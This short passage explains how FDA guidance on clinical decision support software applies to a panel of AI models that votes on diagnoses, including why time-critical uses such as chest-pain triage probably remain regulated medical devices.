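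The guidance's examples include software that suggests a differential from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Such software may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, but a 2–1 vote among models does not establish that they are. Software that analyses medical images is still a device, as is software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals.

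The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet the independent review condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its advice. A panel of models for patients with sudden chest pain would therefore probably still be a medical device, even if its screen explained the vote clearly.
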